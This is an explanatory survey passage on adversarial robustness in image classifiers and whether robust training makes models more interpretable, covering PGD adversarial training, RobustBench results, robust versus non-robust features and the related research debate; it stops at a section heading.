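# Adversarial robustness and the human interpretability of what models learn

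## Imperceptible attacks, robustness and three meanings of explainable

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer after someone has altered its input to fool it. Interpretability, or explainability, is loosely the extent to which people can understand why a model answers as it does. Research on robustness grew mostly out of worries about security, and research on interpretability out of unease about relying on systems whose workings nobody can follow. The two fields became connected when researchers noticed that visualisations of attack-resistant image classifiers made more sense to people than visualisations of ordinary ones. The significance of that observation depends partly on how well current models resist attack, and partly on what "explainable" means, a word that writers on the subject tend to use in different senses and so misunderstand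 each other.

### What an attack changes

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a list of small changes to those numbers, which an attacker chooses so that the classifier returns a wrong label.

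*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows three perturbations of the same photograph that each make the network VGG-16 mislabel it. VGG-16 had been trained to sort pictures from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. The first perturbation changes only some of the pixels, the second keeps the overall size of the change small, and the third keeps the change to every pixel small. A person can hardly tell any of the altered versions from the original. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because in most directions the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all pictures where the label changes, is far from a typical photograph. The attacker looks for one of the few directions in which it is very close.

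The attacker must keep the size of the perturbation δ, as measured by a norm, within a budget ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. Since a colour value on a screen has 256 levels, the ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by up to eight levels each. The ℓ2 budget is shared across the values, so the attacker can change every value by about 2.3 levels or a single value by half its range.

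Neither norm measures what people can see. A change that is small by these norms can be obvious to a person, and a large one can leave everything the person cares about intact. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper behind the standard defence, chose their budget to capture perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to future research. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automated copyright filter by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen. The viewers don't mind because the content is intact, but the change is huge by any norm, so a defence against small perturbations doesn't address it.

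The opposite failure matters more for explainability. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model within the usual 8/255 budget and showed people the pictures that had fooled it. From this small study they estimate that roughly one in ten attacked pictures no longer fits its label. For example, people who looked at one altered "horse" did not call it a horse either. A model that changes its answer on such a picture counts as fooled, even though its new answer may match what people see.

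### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the answers get worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For each picture *x* with label *y* in the data 𝒟, find the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest; then choose the weights so that this worst loss is small on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a loop called projected gradient descent (PGD):

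1. Begin at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each colour value the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed small step in its direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is and keeping only its sign.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from where it started.
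5. Return to step 2 with the altered picture, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered picture with the original label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and seven rounds of two levels each. The next time a picture comes up, the loop runs again against the updated weights, so the network cannot just memorise one set of attacks. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with ten rounds, a training iteration takes nine times as much computing time as a regular one.

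Mądry and colleagues tested whether the loop finds anything close to the worst perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five sample pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which is good evidence that attacks relying on gradients alone will not do much better. Some other method might still find an isolated, worse perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-round attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training.

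### Robust accuracy and its current level

That 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within the budget. A better attack can only lower the figure, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a fixed ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack on each model and also records any lower result from a tailored attack. One entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and would have ranked first, but RobustBench now lists it at 73.10% after a stronger attack. An ordinary network on the same list correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 0.0% of attacked ones.

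In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 models on four of the leaderboard's tracks. The table below combines Bunzel's figures with the leaderboard's own.

| Benchmark | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | RobustBench |
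| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | Bunzel |

Bunzel's two figures are probably a little high, because they are AutoAttack scores of MeanSparse models, and other MeanSparse entries lost two or three points to stronger attacks. In July 2026 the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10. Work outside the leaderboard has reported higher robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a giant model trained on a web-scale dataset beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, and Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025).

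If a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels, the 73.71% score is best compared with a ceiling of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws, which extrapolate from models of different sizes, also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, far beyond practical reach with the methods of 2024. The existing score may also be partly inflated. The top CIFAR-10 models train on millions of synthetic pictures, and *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test pictures with the closest synthetic look-alikes benefit most. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic pictures could match the robustness gained from the full set.

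Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel puts the average loss, relative to normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, between 3.5 points (CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget) and 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). So in all the experiments that follow, a "robust" model is one that keeps its answer on many attacked pictures, but not all, and is somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones.

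### Three things "explainable" can mean

RobustBench lists interpretability among the reasons for studying robustness. In 2020 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that robust networks seemed easier for people to understand, because their internal representations looked closer to human intuitions, but added that this still needed confirming. Being close to human intuitions and being easy to understand are different properties, and the literature uses "explainable" in at least three senses.

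**The model's gradients or visualisations look meaningful.** This usually refers to the input gradient, the direction in which changing each pixel would most change the model's output. It is similar to the quantity in step 2 of the attack loop, but uses the model's output in place of the loss. Drawn as a picture, it becomes a saliency map, which is bright where a tiny change would most affect the output. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the map tends to look like static; for an adversarially trained one, it is sparser and follows the object. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, sum up earlier findings by calling such maps "perceptually aligned, and hence more interpretable". But perceptual alignment doesn't guarantee interpretability. An input gradient describes how the output reacts to very small changes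 around one picture, and a map can resemble a dog without showing why the model answered "dog".

**The model responds to what people respond to.** This is a claim about behaviour, so it can be tested without looking inside the model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. On the pictures made to have a given model disagree with another, each of the four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

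The near-chance figure is less bad than it sounds, because the average over the four models had to be around 50%. The two models paired for each picture give opposite answers, so exactly one of them can agree with any given person. The result does show that none of the four models reliably agreed with people. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models' agreement was well above chance even though the pictures were chosen to be hard for models of this type.

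**A person can predict or reconstruct the computation.** A model is explainable in this sense if someone who has studied it can work out its answer to a new input in advance, or say what would change if a particular internal part were missing. The raw activity inside a network is little help, because a single unit often takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one tool for separating these patterns. It is a second network that converts the activity at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the original activity from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active entries, so the SAE learns to use only a few entries for each input. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it, but this does not show how the rest of the network uses it.

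A system can have one of these properties and completely lack another. A linear classifier on raw pixels computes a weighted sum that anyone with patience can recompute by hand, but its weights may look like noise and its mistakes may baffle people. Nobody can reconstruct the computation in a human colleague's visual cortex, even though her judgements of pictures match other people's very well.

### Can a model pass the test and stay opaque?

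The Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between a measure and the goal it stood for once someone optimises the measure. Adversarial training provides an example. Mądry and colleagues tried training networks on a faster version of the attack, which takes one large step instead of several small ones. When the perturbation budget was large, the networks learned to handle the narrow family of perturbations that the one-step attack produces, but had no robustness against the full attack. Accuracy under the one-step attack might have seemed to measure robustness until networks were trained on that attack. Gilmer and colleagues, in a single sentence, place adversarial robustness as a whole under Goodhart's law. The worry for explainability is that robust accuracy may once have been a fair sign that a model responds to pictures as people do, but training now optimises it directly.

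Researchers disagree about whether a model could be robust yet fail on every meaning of "explainable", with gradients that look like static, responses that people do not share and a computation that nobody can follow. Some think this unlikely, because robust training makes a model drop its non-robust features, the faint patterns that an attacker can overturn, and rely on patterns that people recognise. Others think readable gradients are a mathematical by-product of penalising sensitivity to small changes, and would appear whatever the model had learned. A third group attributes both vulnerability to attack and opacity to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They expect that reducing the overlap between features would make models harder to fool and easier to read. Sceptics think robust accuracy is a proxy that training can raise while the model's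 decisions stay opaque.

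## The view that robust training teaches features people recognise

The fullest case for a link between robustness and explainability comes from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, which also developed the standard defence. Someone looking at a photograph of a dog does not notice if the colour values shift by a few levels, so whatever they use to recognise the dog must survive the shift. Adversarial training makes a network ignore the same small changes, so it must stop using any pattern that a small change can erase or reverse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, infer that the patterns it keeps will be closer to the ones people use.

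In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) describe robustness as a prior, an assumption that designers build into a model before training. They compare robustness to the convolutional layers of image networks, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. On this view, designers who choose which changes a network must ignore also partly choose which features it can learn.

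People don't rely on patterns that vanish under imperceptible changes, but many patterns that survive such changes still mean nothing to people. From this argument, we can expect a robust network to be more like a person than an ordinary network is, but we can't tell how close it will come.

### Ten thousand weak clues against one strong one

To show why ordinary training favours fragile patterns, Tsipras and colleagues use a model simple enough to work through by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. The paper leaves d open, but its main calculation requires η to be at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 when d is 10,000.

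The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak coordinates keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. The strong coordinate is right only 95% of the time, so training for accuracy alone will rely on the weak ones.

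If an attacker can move every coordinate by up to 0.06, they can push all the weak coordinates against the label and change their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier that averages them is then right about 0.1% of the time. At worst, the strong coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.94 in magnitude and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is still right 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule can have both the high accuracy and the robustness. In one example out of twenty, the strong coordinate points the wrong way, and a classifier that is right much more than 95% of the time must side with the weak coordinates in those cases. But the attacker can take a normal example, in which all the clues agree, and make its weak coordinates look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The classifier cannot tell this example from the one-in-twenty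 case, so it sides with the weak coordinates again and is wrong. Normal examples are 19 times as common as the exceptions, which is where the bound comes from. If the strong coordinate is right with probability p, a classifier with error rate δ on unaltered examples has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \;=\; 19\,\delta \quad\text{for } p=0.95.$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered examples can thus be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on unaltered examples can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

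A further theorem covers what training finds for a linear classifier when the weak coordinates are slightly clearer (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 here). Ordinary training gives accuracy above 99% on unaltered examples and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% on both, against any attack budget below 1. The robust classifier is also much easier to explain, because it relies on one number, while the ordinary one adds up thousands. But this is partly because the model assumes a single strong clue. Real pictures might contain many robust patterns, some as hard to name as the weak ones.

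### Robust and non-robust features defined

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the contrast into formal definitions. A feature is any function f that takes a picture and returns a number, scaled so that across the data its mean is 0 and its variance 1. A measure of how furry a picture looks would count, and so would a measure of some texture too faint to see. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

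$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

It is a robust feature if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

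In the worked example, the strong coordinate has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under the attack. The average of the weak coordinates, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under the same attack. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness without the attack, so it does not favour the strong coordinate.

Robust training need not remove a fragile feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points, where the best classifier gives each direction a weight inversely proportional to the variance of the data along it. A narrow direction gets a large weight, and a step that looks tiny to a person can cross the whole cloud. Robust training behaves as if the variance s along each direction were larger:

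$$s_{\text{robust}}=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

Here λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 10, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, which cuts the weight on that direction about fourteenfold. A variance of 1 becomes 1.19, which cuts the weight by only a sixth. So the classifier still uses the fragile directions, but much less.

### Training on one kind of feature at a time

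Nobody can list the features in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. To build a training set of mostly robust features, they started with an adversarially trained (robust) network. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last internal layer produced almost the same output for it as for the original. They gave the new picture the original's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores should come from the random starting picture, so they should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

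They then trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested them on the original test set with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5:

| Training pictures | Training method | Unaltered | Attacked, 0.25 | Attacked, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
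| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the pictures alone raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. Robust accuracy also rose when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the pictures, so the pictures did not merely encode the first network's weights. The result is still far below that of adversarial training, especially at the larger budget.

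In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a wrong label and perturbed the picture, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network predicted that label. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures with the wrong labels and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

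When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. In another version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned only from what people can see would get nearly every test picture wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the scores for the two versions were 87.9% and 64.4% respectively. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify unaltered pictures.

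This could also explain why a perturbation made to fool one network often fools others. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bug. If networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile but useful patterns, however, one perturbation can mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. Those that learned more from the version with consistent wrong labels were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

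Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. If they are right, methods that tidy up an ordinary network's saliency map hide part of what the network uses, and explanations that are both faithful and understandable have to begin with a change in training.

### The pictures that robust networks produce

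The visual evidence came before these experiments. Tsipras and colleagues found that gradients were noisy in standard networks and readable in robustly trained ones, for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet animals. They only clipped and rescaled the gradients. They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar finding on digits and characters, using training that penalised large gradients.

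Tsipras and colleagues also ran attacks with budgets much larger than those used in training. On the ImageNet animals, for instance, they trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and attacked with one of 40. When the target was an ordinary network, the attacked picture looked like a noisy version of the original. When it was a robust network, the picture often looked like an animal of another class. So to change a robust network's answer, the attack had to add features that a person would also recognise. They called these experiments exploratory.

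Engstrom and colleagues studied a network's representation of a picture, meaning the activity in the last layer before the output. Starting from one picture, they adjusted the pixels to match the representation of a different target picture. With an ordinary network, the altered picture could match the target's representation while looking almost unchanged. With a robust network, the altered picture came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data. If the pixels had to stay close to the starting picture, the robust network's representation could not get close to the target's.

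Engstrom and colleagues also looked at single components of the representation, by changing a picture to make one component as active as possible. For ordinary networks this tends to produce meaningless textures, so researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Engstrom and colleagues object that nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the constraints. Their robust networks needed no such constraints, and a given component produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting pictures. The test pictures that activated the component most also showed that pattern. By stopping the process early, they could edit a photograph, for example by adding "stripes" or "red limbs" to an animal, while leaving the rest mostly intact.

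These results are hard to explain if robust networks learn only small corrections around each training picture. But Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not measure how many components other people could name. A network's output is a weighted sum of these components, so being able to name them would be a real step towards predicting its answers, though the researchers did not try to make such predictions.

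### Bugs as well as features

Several researchers tested the MIT claims in the online journal *Distill* in 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a classifier on only ten provably robust features to measure how far the wrongly labelled pictures might contain faint traces of robust features. With random wrong labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy, so visible patterns may account for a good part of the 63.3%. With consistent wrong labels, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh therefore found the version with consistent labels more convincing, and the MIT group replied that they had designed it to rule out this kind of leakage.

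In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that some perturbations carry no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but leave ten others unaffected. With the ℓ∞ budget, only 0.8% of these also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A network trained on images with the new perturbations and consistent wrong labels classified only 2.5% of real test images correctly. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. As long as some examples come from such features, fixing the bugs won't make a model robust.

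Nakkiran's figures also complicate that reply's claim that networks trained on consistent wrong labels prefer the non-robust patterns to the robust ones, because the preference seems to depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks, the ℓ2 networks gave the true label 33.2% of the time and the misleading one, which matches the visible content of the training pictures, 27.3% of the time. For ℓ∞ the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so those networks relied more on what people can see.

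Nakkiran also calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for any robust feature it is possible to construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is broader than the intuitive idea. They argue that their experiments support a narrower claim, since a network could not have learned to classify real pictures from such artificial features.

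Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats the experiment as a case of learning from another model's mistakes. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that all had wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. The MIT group replied that the labels pass on features in this case too. If a model labels a horse on green grass "frog", a new network can learn from it that green goes with frogs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that the sceptics ended up replicating and extending the original findings. That seems fair on whether useful fragile patterns exist, but the exchange left open what those patterns are.

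### Fragments of visible things, or shortcuts

The MIT papers tend to treat non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suspected that many of these features are small pieces of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. A slight change can disrupt such a piece even though the whole animal remains visible.

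They trained a network on perturbed pictures with random wrong labels, so that it should have learned mostly non-robust features. Then they tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only a robust network's features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, it should have scored no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored between 21% and 23%. Leakage could explain part of this, so they repeated the test with consistent wrong labels, which make robust features count against the correct answer. The score fell to between 11% and 14%. On the nine groups of ImageNet animals, where chance is about 11%, this stricter test gave 22% to 24%. The overlap is therefore clearer on the animals than on CIFAR-10, where it is slight.

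This undermines the sharp contrast between human and alien patterns more than the definitions, which sort features by how they behave under attack and not by what they depict. It does suggest that robust training discards some detail that a person could have understood. Another of their results supports this: an ordinary network scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from another ordinary network, 79.9% on pictures rebuilt from a slightly robust one (budget 1/16), and only 56.3% when the budget was 1. Features learned with a little robustness seem to be widely shared between networks, while strong robustness may discard useful ones.

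Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenge the idea that non-robust features are genuine properties of the pictures. They argue that a genuinely useful feature should help under many ways of learning, not only when a network learns from labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 by the MIT method and trained networks on it in four ways: learning from labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then used a simple classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned about the classes. In the least favourable of the four settings, training on robust features retained 79.1% of the accuracy achieved with the original pictures, while training on non-robust features retained only 30.7%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

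The test itself may cause part of that gap. The pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network mostly look like their random starting pictures, and training without labels does little to make a network record a faint pattern on top of a clear but irrelevant scene. The result still supports the view that robust features are the meaningful ones, mainly by weakening the claim that the fragile patterns are just as real.

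Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust pictures had little robustness, which is harder to reconcile with the MIT account. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One network trained with labels kept only 12.37% accuracy, and the other ways of learning gave almost no robustness. The exact figure matters less than the general weakness, because choices such as how to augment the training pictures make a large difference. Removing fragile patterns from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust, and Li and colleagues conclude that some of the vulnerability comes from the model. The MIT group had already said in 2019 that they did not blame the data alone.

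### The view in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently accepted the MIT group's observation more readily than its explanation. Lunk and colleagues, for example, take the readable saliency maps as given and try to explain why they are sparse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), whose title replies directly to Ilyas and colleagues, attributes adversarial examples to how networks store features. Reznik and colleagues found in 2026 that robust models agree with people less often than people agree with each other. This is evidence against any claim that robustness is enough to make a model categorise as people do, but it is compatible with the original papers' more modest claim that robust training moves a network's features closer to human ones.

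## The view that readable gradients are a mathematical by-product

The MIT group took readable gradients as a sign that robust training had changed what a network learns. But robust training also limits how strongly the output can react to small changes in the picture, and the input gradient measures that reaction. This limit alone might make the gradient readable, in which case a readable gradient would be weak evidence that the network uses the patterns people use. No single paper makes this case in full. It draws on several mathematical explanations, some more compatible than others with the MIT group's account.

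### Readable gradients without standard adversarial training

If readable gradients came from some peculiarity of adversarial training, other defences should not produce them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of a picture:

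$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

Here f is the original network and σ is the strength of the noise. If the smoothed network gives its top class a score of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the averaging guarantees that no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)] can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this limit is 0.64.

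Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network trained with random noise but no attacks. They altered photographs over 300 steps, within a very large ℓ2 budget of 40, to raise the smoothed network's score for a chosen class. The photographs came to resemble that class, as they had in the MIT group's experiments with adversarially trained networks. Strong noise (σ = 1) tended to produce one whole object, while weak noise (σ = 0.25) tended to scatter parts of the object around the picture. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made little visible difference.

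Kaur and colleagues concluded that readable gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. Their result does not show which of the two views is right, because random noise also obscures faint patterns and so may change which features a network learns. But *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect some direct effect on the gradient, because it derives a hidden gradient-alignment objective from training on noisy pictures.

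Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, kept adversarial training but shrank the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets from one to eight levels per colour value and attacked them with ten rounds of PGD:

| Training budget | Unaltered | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
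| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients followed the object in all four adversarially trained networks, including the one trained with a budget of 1/255. Attacks with a budget of 32/255 turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars. The 1/255 network is hardly robust by the usual 8/255 standard, but it withstands about a third of the attacks at 4/255, which almost always fool the ordinary network. Readable gradients therefore seem to require very little robustness, though perhaps some.

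Another of their experiments counts against the view that the gradients are only a by-product. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. The ordinary network scored 53.98%, the one trained with a budget of 1/255 scored 75.99%, and the one trained with 8/255 scored 69.25%. Training with weak random noise worked nearly as well as training with weak attacks, at 74.65%. A tidier gradient would not by itself help a network recognize digits in an unfamiliar style, so these networks had probably learned more general features too.

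### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the picture

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) start with a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. If z is the list of weights, the total for a picture x is ⟨x, z⟩, and its gradient with respect to x is z for every picture.

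An attacker who adds a perturbation e changes the score by ⟨e, z⟩. For a given size of e, the change is largest when e points along z or directly against it, and it then equals ‖e‖‖z‖. To flip the sign, the attacker needs ‖e‖‖z‖ to exceed |⟨x, z⟩|. The distance from the picture to the decision boundary is therefore

$$\text{distance}(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|,$$

where φ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment, because it measures how closely the gradient resembles the picture. In a linear classifier, alignment and robustness are the same number. The only way to move the boundary further from a given picture is to turn the gradient towards that picture.

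Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 20 in the ℓ2 norm. If the decision boundary is 0.5 away, the cosine between the gradient and the picture is 0.025. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the picture, so this gradient would look much like static. If the boundary is 2 away, the cosine is 0.1. The gradient is still nearly perpendicular to the picture, but it contains a definite trace of the picture.

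Two things loosen this connection in a real network. A network adds constants, called biases, to its weighted sums, and these can move the boundary further away without turning the gradient. Also, when there are many classes, the distance depends on the gap between the top score and its nearest rival, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of the top score alone. Etmann and colleagues prove that

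$$\text{distance}(x)\;\le\;\text{alignment}(x)\;+\;\|x\|\,\|\bar g^{\dagger}-\bar g\|\;+\;\frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|}.$$

This estimate of the distance treats the network as linear around the picture. Here g is the gradient of the top score, g† is the gradient of the gap, the bars mean that both are rescaled to length 1, and β† is the biases' contribution to the gap. Greater robustness guarantees greater alignment only if the last two terms stay small.

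To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, and varied its strength to get different levels of robustness. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. For individual pictures, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST, but not visibly correlated in any of the ImageNet networks. Etmann and colleagues attributed this difference to the ImageNet networks being much less linear. The linear argument may explain why robust ImageNet networks have more readable maps on average, but it can't explain why the map for a particular photograph is readable.

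They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In MNIST the background pixels are zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to ⟨x, z⟩, even when a missing stroke distinguishes one digit from another. A gradient identical to the photograph would have perfect alignment without indicating which parts mattered.

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove that gradients that copy the training examples can be optimal. They consider data so sparse that a model can change its loss on any one training example without affecting the others, and they limit the size of the model's gradient and offset at each example. Under these conditions, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a gradient at each training example that is proportional to that example. It is also as robust around those examples as the conditions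 allow. They liken this classifier to the matched filters used in radar, which detect a signal by comparing it with a stored copy.

Their proof doesn't require the labels to be correct, so in principle a network trained on photographs with random labels could have gradients that look just like photographs. But the theorem only covers training examples, and in Walker and colleagues' experiments the alignment weakened as they added more altered copies of the training pictures. The theorem may therefore apply only loosely to image networks trained on large, heavily augmented datasets.

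### Robustness off the data manifold

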